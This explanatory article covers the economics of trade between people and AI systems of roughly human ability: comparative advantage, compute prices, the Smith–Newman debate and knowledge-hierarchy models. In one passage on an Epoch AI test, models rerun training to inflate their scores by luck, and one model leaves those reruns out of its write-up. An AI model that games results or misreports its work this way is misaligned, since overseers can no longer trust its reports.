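# Gains from trade between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability

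## What the intermediate era is, and what trade with an AI system means

Gains from trade are the extra output or satisfaction that two parties get from specialising and exchanging, compared with having no dealings. Economists developed the idea for countries and people, but it also applies to people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems as long as their strengths differ. In late 2026 they differ a great deal. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks step by step with software tools, can finish some programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day, but the best agents fail at more than a third of ordinary office chores.

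The intermediate era is the period in which AI systems match or beat people at much work but are not vastly more capable in every area. During this period, people and AI systems can produce more by dividing the work than by each doing some of everything. The size of the gain depends on what each is good at, while who receives it depends on prices and ownership.

### The economic terms

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use an everyday example to show why a capable person hires a less capable one. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes. Suppose she could finish the return in one hour, while the accountant needs three. She then has an absolute advantage at tax returns, meaning she can produce one with fewer resources than the accountant can.

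The lawyer still gains by hiring the accountant because of opportunity cost, which is the most valuable thing someone gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. An hour on her own taxes costs the lawyer $1,000 in fees. If the accountant could earn $200 doing something else in those three hours, the return costs only $200 when the accountant does it. The accountant therefore has a comparative advantage at tax returns, meaning the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if slower or worse at it.

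Any fee between $200 and $1,000 leaves both of them better off. The total gain is $800 whatever the fee, and the fee determines how they split it. At $300, the lawyer gains $700 and the accountant $100; at $900, the shares reverse. In economics, the terms of trade are the rate at which one party's product exchanges for the other's.

For an AI system, the scarce resource is compute, the computing capacity it needs to run. An operator can start another copy of a model in moments, but every copy occupies chips that could have run something else. The opportunity cost of a piece of AI work is therefore the best other job the same compute could have done. Even if an AI system were better than every accountant at tax returns, its operator might still leave them to accountants if the chips could earn more on other work. Salib and Goldstein's case rests partly on the claim that people may keep a comparative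 advantage somewhere even after AI systems surpass them at every valuable task. Comparative advantage alone does not determine how much people would earn from that work.

### A profile of abilities, not a level

The obvious way to mark out the era is by a level of intelligence. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the days of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, puts its beginning at the point where AI "begins to modestly exceed human capability across almost all economically meaningful tasks". But the essay's own examples sit badly with a single level. Computers were astronomically ahead of people at multiplying large numbers, well ahead at chess, and behind any competent person at writing a novel or a large program. (Programming has moved a long way since.)

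More importantly, levels of ability give no information about gains from trade, which come from differences in relative strength across tasks. An AI system exactly ten times as productive as a given person at every task would have no comparative advantage over that person, and the two would gain nothing by specialising. A useful definition therefore has to describe how productive the system is relative to a person at each task.

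Salib and Goldstein approach the era by considering the risk of conflict between humans and AI. They take their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from OpenAI's charter, under which AGI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable" work, and they set aside whether such a system is conscious. They sort systems by power, meaning what a system can accomplish in the real world. People can shut down a low-power system while losing little, and a high-power system could defeat people while losing little itself. If a system has moderate power, both sides would lose heavily in a fight, so the prospect of future trade could make peace the better choice. These levels of power help in judging whether a bargain would hold, but they are much less useful for deciding who should do which job, since two systems of equal power could have quite different skills.

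A model that does start from profiles comes from Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind. Every worker in it, human or AI, has a list of scores. In the paper's worked example these are coding, writing and coordination, the last being how well the worker works with others. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both. Output needs both task skills, so Imas and colleagues combine them with a harmonic mean, which pulls the result towards the weaker skill:

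competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone therefore rates only 1.8, and the average over all fourteen people in the example is about 1.69.

"Minimal AGI" is an AI system that scores at least this average and the average person's coordination score, but no higher than the best person at either task. Its coordination score is also below the threshold above which a firm's productivity per worker keeps rising however large the firm grows.

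The bar is lower than the name suggests. An AI system that scored 2 at coding and 2 at writing would clear it with a rating of 2, although a specialist in either task would be more than four times as good at it. A system that scored 9 at coding and 1 at writing would also clear it, with a rating of 1.8. The two would make very different trading partners. The second is worth little without a writer to work with, while the first could fill in passably for whichever specialist is missing.

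The scheme also allows the era to end in more than one way. AI could exceed every person at every task but still be poor at working in large groups, which Imas and colleagues call supercompetent AI. Or it could become extraordinarily good at working in groups while the best human specialists remained ahead of it on some tasks, which they call supercooperative AI. They reserve "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that is both.

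### How uneven AI ability was in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by their time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as how long people take to complete the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

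Models did worse when METR set them tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any particular number of hours. A 27-hour horizon means a 50% chance of completing a well-specified software task that takes a person 27 hours, which is far short of being able to take over 27 hours of somebody's job. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold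 jumps. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in completion times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A harder test is whether AI can do a whole piece of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique humans had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each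 had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to running and analysing the experiments.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal running time, the part that stayed within the task's scope achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs to raise their scores by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

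The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on its attempt to do so. Neither fully solved the task, so having the idea is not the only obstacle. This evidence covers one invention and a handful of runs, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. For anyone buying AI work, though, the inflated write-ups may matter more than the 15%. If a person has to check every result, the cost of checking reduces the gains from trade.

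Figures from inside the AI companies look similar. OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), show that agents' success varied widely by task. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

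In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares such figures with the benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against fast forecasts, and researchers may well give their agents messier jobs than benchmarks contain, but most employers' jobs are messy too.

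AI systems' performance is uneven outside research too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of six models, including the top two in Epoch AI's overall capability ranking, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. ShellBench, a test released on 24 November, consists of 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reports that the best of twelve models completed 62.5% of them.

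This is partly because of how companies train these systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, so it works best where a computer can check the answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the metrics that show faster progress mostly measure programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. If this explanation is right, people's relative strengths should for now be in work whose quality is slow or hard to judge.

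The intermediate era could be short. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Second Thoughts had expected the intermediate era to last years, if not decades. The 2027 forecast concerns absolute advantage in a single occupation, so humans could keep a comparative advantage even if it comes true.

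### Two meanings of trade

People use "trade with AI" for two arrangements. In the first, a customer pays a company to use an AI system it owns, and the company keeps the earnings. Strictly speaking, this is trade between people, with the AI system as a very capable piece of equipment. All ordinary commercial use of AI is of this kind because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, AI systems today belong to the companies that create them.

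In the other arrangement, the AI system is a party to the deal and keeps what it earns. Salib and Goldstein imagine people promising an AI system computing power to pursue its own goals in exchange for the cure for a deadly cancer. Such a contract is at best unenforceable under current law. Unlike renting, it would also require the AI system to have goals that payment could serve.

Specialisation produces the same total gain whether a company owns the AI system or the system is itself a party to the trade. Suppose a firm would pay up to $300 for a market analysis, the compute to produce it costs $20, and the price is $120. The gain is $280, of which the buyer gets $180 and the seller $100. The $100 goes to the company if it owns the AI system, or to the system if it is a party, in which case it can spend the money on more compute or on hiring people.

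The price would probably differ too. Imas and colleagues assume that firms can run as many copies of an AI system as they like for the cost of the compute. In their model, a scarce human skill earns a premium that a skill anyone can copy does not. Competition among such firms would push the price down from $120 towards $20 and give nearly all of the gain to the buyer, although a company with the only good model could keep the price high. An AI system that traded on its own account could turn the job down. It would accept only if the payment served its goals better than the best other use of its time and compute, so $20 might not be enough.

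## How comparative advantage produces gains from trade

A two-task example shows where the gains come from and what determines who gets them. Suppose a firm runs an AI system and needs invoices checked and short sales analyses written. A freelancer can do both tasks, but more slowly than the AI.

| | Checks per hour | Analyses per hour | Opportunity cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | 2 | 1 | 0.5 analyses |
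| AI system (per hour of compute) | 8 | 12 | 1.5 analyses |

A check takes the freelancer half an hour, in which she could have written half an analysis. It takes the AI system only seven and a half minutes, but in that time it could have written one and a half. The freelancer is therefore the slower checker and the cheaper one. She gains by selling checks at any price above 0.5 analyses, and the firm gains by buying them at any price below 1.5. (Counting pay in analyses keeps money out of the picture for now.)

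In this example, the AI system and the freelancer each work ten hours, and the firm needs 20 checks. Without trade, the AI system spends 2.5 hours on the checks and writes 90 analyses in the other 7.5, while the freelancer writes 10, for a total of 100. If the freelancer does all the checks instead, the AI system can write analyses for the full ten hours and produces 120. At a price of one analysis per check, the freelancer ends up with 20 analyses rather than 10, and the firm with 100 rather than 90.

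The price could have been anything between 0.5 and 1.5 analyses per check, because 20 checks exactly fill her day. Suppose instead that the firm needs 60 checks. She can do only 20, so the AI system has to do the other 40, which takes five hours and leaves time for 60 analyses. Each check she does now frees enough compute for 1.5 analyses, and if several firms are in the same position, they will bid her price up to 1.5. She then earns 3 analyses an hour. The firm pays her 30 analyses and keeps 30, exactly what it would have had without her, so she gets the whole gain. If the firm needs only 10 checks, freelancers with time to spare undercut one another until the price falls to 0.5, and the firm gets the whole gain.

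The scarcer party in a trade does better. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, points out that a smaller Chinese workforce would raise Chinese income per head and reduce America's gain from trade. By this logic, people would benefit from being far outnumbered by AI workers, as long as AI systems still had to do some of the work that people sell.

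### When the AI system improves

Suppose the AI system doubles its speed at both tasks, to 16 checks or 24 analyses an hour. It still gives up 1.5 analyses for each check it does, so the freelancer can still earn up to 3 analyses an hour. On the day with 60 checks, her share of the total falls from half to a sixth, but she still gets 30 analyses, as she would if the AI system became a thousand times faster at both tasks.

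Now suppose the AI system improves only at checks, from 8 an hour to 24. In the time it takes to do a check, it could write 0.5 analyses, the same as the freelancer. A firm that needs 20 checks can do them in 50 minutes of compute and still produce 110 analyses, while the freelancer writes 10. The total of 120 is what the two would have produced by specialising, so there is no longer any gain from trade. If the price had been one analysis per check, her income for the day falls from 20 analyses to 10, and the firm's rises from 100 to 110. Her income would not have changed if the AI system had become a thousand times faster at both tasks. If it gets faster still at checks alone, she should write analyses and buy any checks she needs.

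If the AI system improved only at analyses, she would benefit. At 24 analyses and 8 checks an hour, it would give up 3 analyses for each check it did, and her highest possible pay would double. The effect on her therefore depends on which task the AI system improves at, as well as by how much.

Samuelson's example of trade between the United States and China shows that a country can gain or lose when its trading partner becomes more productive. American workers start out forty times as productive as Chinese workers at making one good and two and a half times as productive at making another. Trade lets each country specialise and doubles real income in both. If China then becomes four times as productive at the good it already exports, Americans gain because their imports get cheaper. But if China instead improves at making America's export good until the relative costs of the two goods are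 the same in both countries, trade stops. American income per head falls from 1.0 back to its pre-trade level of 0.5, even though the world can now produce more. Samuelson calls this loss permanent, meaning that it lasts as long as the new technology does, but adds that tariffs would not necessarily help.

### What the price of compute does to pay

The freelancer needs money to buy food, so the dollar value of her work matters. An hour of her checking saves the firm a quarter of an hour of compute. If compute rents for $40 an hour, the firm will pay her at most $10 for that hour, and if compute rents for $4, at most $1. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and her hour is still worth three analyses, but at the lower rent the compute for each analysis costs 33 cents instead of $3.33.

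Imas and colleagues reach a similar limit in their model, where hiring a worker with exactly the AI system's abilities saves a firm the cost of one machine. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, wages converge on the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, according to the economics website Econlib.

The limit rises if somebody has to look over the AI system's output. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a paper on why job losses from AI show up before new jobs do, models the choice for a task that takes a person one hour. The firm gives the task to AI when the compute, plus the paid time for human review and correction, costs no more than the person's wage. Rearranging that condition gives the most that a person can charge and still get the work:

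highest wage = cost of compute / (1 − hours of review)

If every hour's worth of checks requires 12 minutes of review, the freelancer's limit rises from $10 to $12.50. If it requires half an hour, the limit doubles to $20. At the lower compute price, however, the doubled limit is only $2.

### Smith's argument from scarce compute

Whether comparative advantage supports a decent living therefore depends a great deal on how valuable compute stays. The economics writer Noah Smith has made the best-known case for optimism. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, grants at the outset that AI may become better than people at every task, and still considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people will have well-paid work. The argument has five steps:

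1. Every use of AI takes some compute, and at any given time the world has only a finite amount of it.
2. Human work takes no compute. The shortage is what Smith calls a "producer-specific constraint", because it limits AI and not people.
3. When AI can do almost anything, its many uses compete for that compute, so every job it does has an opportunity cost.
4. Some jobs that AI would do better than people are therefore not worth the compute, and employers will hire people for them.
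5. A society with that much AI would be extremely rich and could pay those people well.

Smith illustrates this step of the argument with a medical example. Suppose some amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI produces five times as much value as the human doctor, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so it makes more sense for the human to see the patient. Smith adds that in a country with an average income of $10 million, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for the appointment.

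The second step is the most likely to fail. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them because the land for stables and the human labour of looking after horses had become more valuable in other uses. The same could happen to people if the energy they need becomes more valuable in data centres. Smith doubted this mainly because of Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If chips are that hard to make, chips rather than energy will limit the amount of AI.

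The 2026 repost of Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* clarifies that people will keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people. Most readers had taken the essay as a promise that there would always be good jobs. The limit could come from a shortage of compute or from legal restrictions on the energy and land that go to data centres. Smith now presents the essay as an argument for some such restriction, though perhaps not the hard cap that Bernie Sanders wants. The emphasis has changed considerably, since Smith originally offered the hope that the difficulty of making chips might be enough without government help.

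Many readers had objected that compute would become cheap. In the comments at Noahpinion, Smith replied that a fall in the physical cost of AI does not lower its opportunity cost, which rises as AI produces more value. Another reader then described what a firm would do if an AI system earned $1,000 an hour trading stocks. The firm would start more copies until the next one would earn less than $100 an hour, then start copies that work as doctors until one more would earn only the cent an hour it costs to run. People could then compete only by charging less than a cent an hour.

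The reader is right that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't imply that the $2,000 in Smith's example stays high as the supply of compute grows. That figure has to be what someone would pay to use one more unit of compute for engineering. Smith is also right that it never falls to zero as long as compute is limited. But if compute costs $4 an hour, the freelancer can earn at most $1. Pay stays high only if demand for the most valuable AI work keeps up with the supply of compute, and that claim needs its own evidence.

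### Newman's objections

A few days after Smith's essay appeared, the technology blogger Steve Newman answered it in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, published on Am I Stronger Yet. He accepts the principle but objects that it rests on assumptions that would fail in a world full of very capable AI.

One such assumption is that the slower worker's product is just as good. Newman would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Lower quality matters less when somebody can catch and fix poor work. If one in four of the freelancer's checks needs redoing, she delivers 1.5 good checks an hour and gives up two-thirds of an analysis for each, still far less than the 1.5 analyses the AI system gives up per check. After a botched operation, a second attempt may come too late, and a lower fee does not make up for that.

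Newman also argues that AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person. In the invoice example, each check that moves to the freelancer yields a gain of one analysis, or five minutes of compute, so a handover that uses just five minutes of compute cancels the gain. If the AI system becomes twice as fast at both tasks and handovers take as much compute as before, two and a half minutes are enough. An equal speedup at both tasks therefore leaves the freelancer's pay safe only if handovers get faster too.

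*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) formalizes this problem for jobs made up of successive steps. Suppose a person can do the middle step by hand for less than it costs to get an acceptable result from AI, counting failed attempts. If AI does the steps on either side, giving the middle one to the person adds the work of checking what came before and handing the result on afterwards. It can be cheaper to let AI do all the steps and check only the final result. The paper proves that for some neighbouring steps this holds however large the person's advantage on the middle step is. Comparing workers one task at a time, as the invoice example does, will therefore overstate how much work goes to people.

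In their March 2024 emails, the two mostly discuss a different objection, that the supply of compute can grow. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman imagines a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. Compute is limited on any given day, but the overlord could put every spare resource into making more of it, replacing farmland with solar panels and building robots from materials that would have maintained houses. Newman asks why the overlord would hold back on chip factories to keep inefficient workers alive.

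Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves, and agreed that comparative advantage needs a limit on how much compute the overlord can build. Whether such a limit exists "depends on technological considerations". Newman also doubted that Rock's Law would impose such a limit, since the world could build more factories at the higher price or keep building the previous generation. Smith agreed without elaborating.

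Smith's proposed remedy was a single rule limiting the energy data centres may use. Another possibility was to nationalise natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. The two eventually agreed that people will have plenty of work if a natural limit on AI exists or governments impose one, and that people could live without work if governments share out the wealth. They also agreed that if none of this happens, many could become destitute. Smith added that even then the danger arises only if AI replaces the full range of human skills. Newman said he did not expect a serious natural limit.

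The markets for chips and compute since then give each of them some support. Compute has been scarce for reasons of its own, as Smith's argument requires. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent on a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. A Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives an hourly cloud price of $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month. If the freelancer's rival ran on such chips, the most she could charge would have risen by 22% that month without any change in her skills.

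Buyers and builders have also responded to scarcity much as Newman would expect. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. By late November there was a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A year of prices shows that the ceiling on pay can move quickly in both directions, though it cannot show what will happen over decades.

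Econlib instead bases its case for lasting scarcity on the physical limits of chips. Today's chips have features about 48 nanometres apart, and a carbon atom is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so it estimates that density could improve 140-fold. This is weak support for lasting scarcity, because a limit on density doesn't limit the number of chips. Econlib also notes that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, so most of that fall must have come from something other than denser chips.

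### Why the cost ratios differ

People and AI systems have different relative strengths partly because they learn from different data. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) models them as the same kind of learner with different amounts of computing power and different experience. AI systems learn skills that come from records, such as codified knowledge and patterns of analysis, from their training text. Other skills come from living through situations. A teacher learns to notice when a pupil has shut down, and a clinician learns from sitting with many patients through bad news. AI systems may train on the notes these people write afterwards, but not on the experience itself.

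In tasks where analysis can substitute for experience, an AI system may make up for its lack of experience with more analysis, and the job goes to whoever does it more cheaply. If a task requires experience that analysis can't replace, a learner without any produces nothing useful, however far the price of compute falls. Wong calls these tasks the permanent human domain.

Wong opens with IKEA, whose chatbot Billie, launched in 2021, was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries within two years. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in roughly €1.3 billion. Design advice is, if anything, the easier job by the usual measures of complexity, but it involves planning a room with the customer.

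Wong also scored 746 occupations on how much they involve caring for, persuading and coordinating people, and compared the scores with three measures of exposure to AI. Jobs with higher scores were more exposed, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.54, mostly because such jobs also tend to be intellectually complex. After Wong controlled for complexity, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.22. The usual measures can therefore group nurses with paralegals, even though their work differs greatly in how much it depends on dealing with people.

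This shows a gap in the measures, not that AI systems are bad at relational work. The conclusion that the human domain is permanent depends on the assumption that AI systems have no data at all on first-personal skills, which seems too strong. A camera in a classroom would record the pupil's posture and what the teacher did next, and a developer could train on the recordings. They might be a poor substitute for being there, but they would still make the barrier a matter of cost rather than a permanent one.

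If Wong is right, people would also have an absolute advantage at these tasks, and Smith's argument would be unnecessary. Newman made this distinction in reply to a reader at Second Thoughts, who had suggested that unusual cases would keep people busy. Someone who can handle a case that AI can't is better than AI at that task, whereas Smith assumed that AI was better at everything.

Bodies are another source of difference. A person already has eyes and hands and uses them for every task. An AI system needs a camera, and perhaps a robot, to look inside a crate, and more compute does not replace them. If the freelancer's checks meant walking round a warehouse, the AI system's cost per check would rise far more than hers, while its cost per analysis would stay the same. Touch matters too. Wong mentions what a surgeon feels through the instruments and a craftsman's sense of materials.

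Humans and AI systems also differ in the costs of learning. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how organisations assign work. In its model, human expertise requires spending on education and experience, while AI may be expensive to develop but cheap to reuse. This favours AI for tasks that recur in huge numbers. If it cost $1 million to teach an AI system a new kind of check, and each check then saved $5, the firm would need 200,000 checks to recover the cost. For a few hundred unusual invoices, it would do better to train the freelancer.

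*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies the automation of visual tasks, assumes that the cost of an AI system rises extremely fast with the capability required of it. A firm might therefore spend less by using AI for the easy bulk of a task and a person for the part that demands the most precision.

Developers can change most of these ratios, and they have a reason to start with the tasks that pay people best. According to Smith, AI engineers and investors ask what people would pay to have done, then try to get AI to do it. In the invoice example, they would choose checks, which sell for up to 1.5 analyses each, and make the one-sided improvement that removes the freelancer's gain.

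## Dividing work by knowledge: who attempts a problem and who handles the exceptions

In the invoice example, the firm can tell a check from an analysis before anyone starts work. It is often harder to tell which jobs need an expert. A customer's complaint may look routine until the person answering it gets stuck. In such cases, the firm has to decide who should try each problem first and who should handle those that remain unsolved.

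In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modelled one way to divide work by knowledge. Less knowledgeable people try every problem first and pass on the ones they can't solve, so experts spend their time only on exceptions. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model and work out who does which job and for what pay.

### Workers and solvers

Each person in the model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. A worker attempts one problem a day, and a solved problem is worth 1. A worker who fails can ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each question takes a fraction *h* of the solver's day, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

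Take a trainee with knowledge 0.2, and let *h* be 0.5. The trainee fails at 80% of problems and so uses 0.4 of a solver's day on average, which means that one solver can support 2.5 trainees. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, this team solves 2.25 problems a day. Working separately, the same people would solve 1.4. Better workers ask less often, so the same solver could support ten workers with knowledge 0.8. The general rule is:

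workers per solver = 1 / (*h* × (1 − worker's knowledge))

Law firms work somewhat like this, with associates passing difficult questions up to partners. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted a model of this kind to data on US lawyers and estimated that the hierarchy raises the lawyers' output by at least 30%.

### Where AI fits in

Ide and Talamàs treat AI as a worker that firms can copy, with every copy having the same knowledge. One unit of compute runs one copy, which does as much work in a day as a person with that knowledge. A firm can have a copy work alone, attempt problems and pass the ones it can't solve to a human, or take on the problems that human workers can't solve.

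In the model, there is far more compute than people can make use of, but also more problems than people and AI together can attempt. Some copies of the AI therefore work alone, and competition sets the rent on compute equal to what such a copy produces. If the AI can solve 85% of problems, a day of compute costs 0.85 units of output.

The trainee's wage follows from this. With the AI as solver, the trainee gets through 85% of problems instead of 20%. The questions use 0.4 of a day of compute, which costs 0.34, and the remaining 0.51 is the wage. In general, a worker who relies on AI for help earns:

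wage = AI's knowledge × (1 − *h* × (1 − worker's knowledge))

Because of comparative advantage, the trainee earns over twice the 0.2 available from working alone, even though the AI can solve every problem the trainee can and many more. People who know less than the AI are less likely to succeed unaided, as IESE Insight explains, so help is worth more to them and they do the routine work. Each problem the trainee solves unaided also saves the AI half a day of compute.

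In the paper's example, people's knowledge varies evenly from 0 to 1. Those below about 0.35 ask the AI for help. Those between 0.35 and 0.85 are better off asking a person, because the AI can solve too few of the problems they can't. People between 0.85 and about 0.95 answer those questions, and the top 5% handle the problems that AI workers fail to solve. Someone who can solve everything can support about 13 AI workers and earns 2 a day, twice what they could produce alone.

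A weaker AI would be worse for the trainee. Before AI arrives, the trainee earns about 0.45. With an AI whose knowledge is 0.425, the wage falls to about 0.33, because the best human solvers switch to supervising AI workers and leave the trainee with less knowledgeable help. An AI with knowledge of 0.85 is good enough to be the trainee's solver, and the wage rises to 0.51. Improvements in AI can therefore hurt a group of workers at first and help them later, although the model doesn't include the cost of moving between jobs.

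### AI that can only advise

So far the AI has been autonomous, meaning it can complete a whole task without needing a human. Many systems can't, for technical or legal reasons. Ide and Talamàs also consider an AI that can answer workers' questions but can't take on problems itself. There is more compute than this advice requires, and the spare compute has no other use, so the rent on compute falls to zero and the trainee keeps the full 0.85.

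Solving the model's equations for an AI with knowledge 0.85, with *h* still at 0.5, gives these daily wages:

| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI | AI that can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the trainee) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 (same as the AI) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 (can solve everything) | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

With autonomous AI, the best expert earns almost four times as much as the trainee. With AI that can only advise, the expert earns only about one and a half times as much, because the AI no longer supplies workers and now competes with the expert at giving advice. The person who knows exactly as much as the autonomous AI loses because firms can rent the same knowledge for 0.85.

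Total output is higher with autonomous AI because some compute would otherwise go unused. A law that required a human to carry out every task would make pay more equal but reduce total output. Ide and Talamàs suggest that autonomy also explains why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. The trials that find the largest gains among the least skilled mostly test AI assistants, which only advise.

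### More compute than work

In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, Garicano (2025) describes compute in the Ide and Talamàs model as abundant relative to human time but scarce relative to opportunities, which are problems that someone can start work on, such as a contract that needs reviewing. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) asks what would happen if compute became abundant relative to opportunities too. The owner of an opportunity could then charge for it.

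Garicano describes three regimes. For an AI that solves 80% of problems, they look like this:

| Regime | Price of a day of compute | Price of an opportunity | Who has work | Who collects the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute | 0.8 | 0 | Everyone | Owners of compute, and workers |
| Abundant compute, autonomous AI | 0 | 0.8 | Only people who know more than the AI | Mostly owners of opportunities |
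| Abundant compute, AI that needs a human act | 0 | 0 | Everyone | Workers |

When compute is scarce, firms pay less knowledgeable people for the compute they save, which Garicano likens to fuel efficiency. Once compute is abundant and AI is autonomous, firms have no reason to pay anyone to save it. An idle copy of the AI can attempt the trainee's problem at no cost and solve it 80% of the time. Comparative advantage doesn't help the trainee, because the AI gives up nothing by doing the work. People who know more than the AI still have jobs, because solving the 20% of problems it can't solve is worth something to whoever owns those problems.

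If every problem requires some human action, people's time limits output and people receive all the income. Wages move closer together because free AI makes up for most of the differences in what people know. Garicano's example is radiology, where liability and the variety of real cases have kept a person involved in each one.

The third regime depends on how long the human act takes, which a simple division into autonomous and non-autonomous AI leaves out. A nurse who has to examine each patient can see only a few an hour. If the law requires only a ten-second signature, one person can approve 360 cases an hour. Firms would then need few signatories, and competition for those jobs could lower pay.

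### The cost of preparing a task

Firms can create more opportunities by turning messy needs into clear, checkable tasks. Someone has to specify the job, provide the right data, verify the result and make it safe to pay for. Garicano gives this preparation a fixed cost per task. Newman similarly complains that explaining a job to a person can take longer than doing it.

If AI solves 80% of tasks worth 1 each, it produces 0.8 per task on average. When preparing a task costs 0.3, firms profit from each new task while compute is free, so they create tasks until all the compute is in use. They then bid its price up to 0.5 per task. If preparation costs 0.9, no firm creates new tasks. AI does the existing ones, the price of compute falls to zero, and less knowledgeable people lose their work.

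Garicano concludes that autonomous AI leads to mass redundancy only if preparing tasks costs at least as much as the AI's work on them is worth. This usefully corrects arguments that consider only how capable AI is. Cheaper verification or clearer liability rules could keep people in work without making them more skilled.

But the result shows only that wages stay above zero. Suppose the trainee works with this AI and preparation costs 0.3. The pair produce 0.8 on average. The firm recovers 0.3 of that for preparation and 0.2 for compute, which leaves the trainee 0.3. Without the preparation cost, the wage would be 0.48. As the cost rises towards 0.8, the wage falls towards zero. Real people would leave well before then, once pay fell below their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept.

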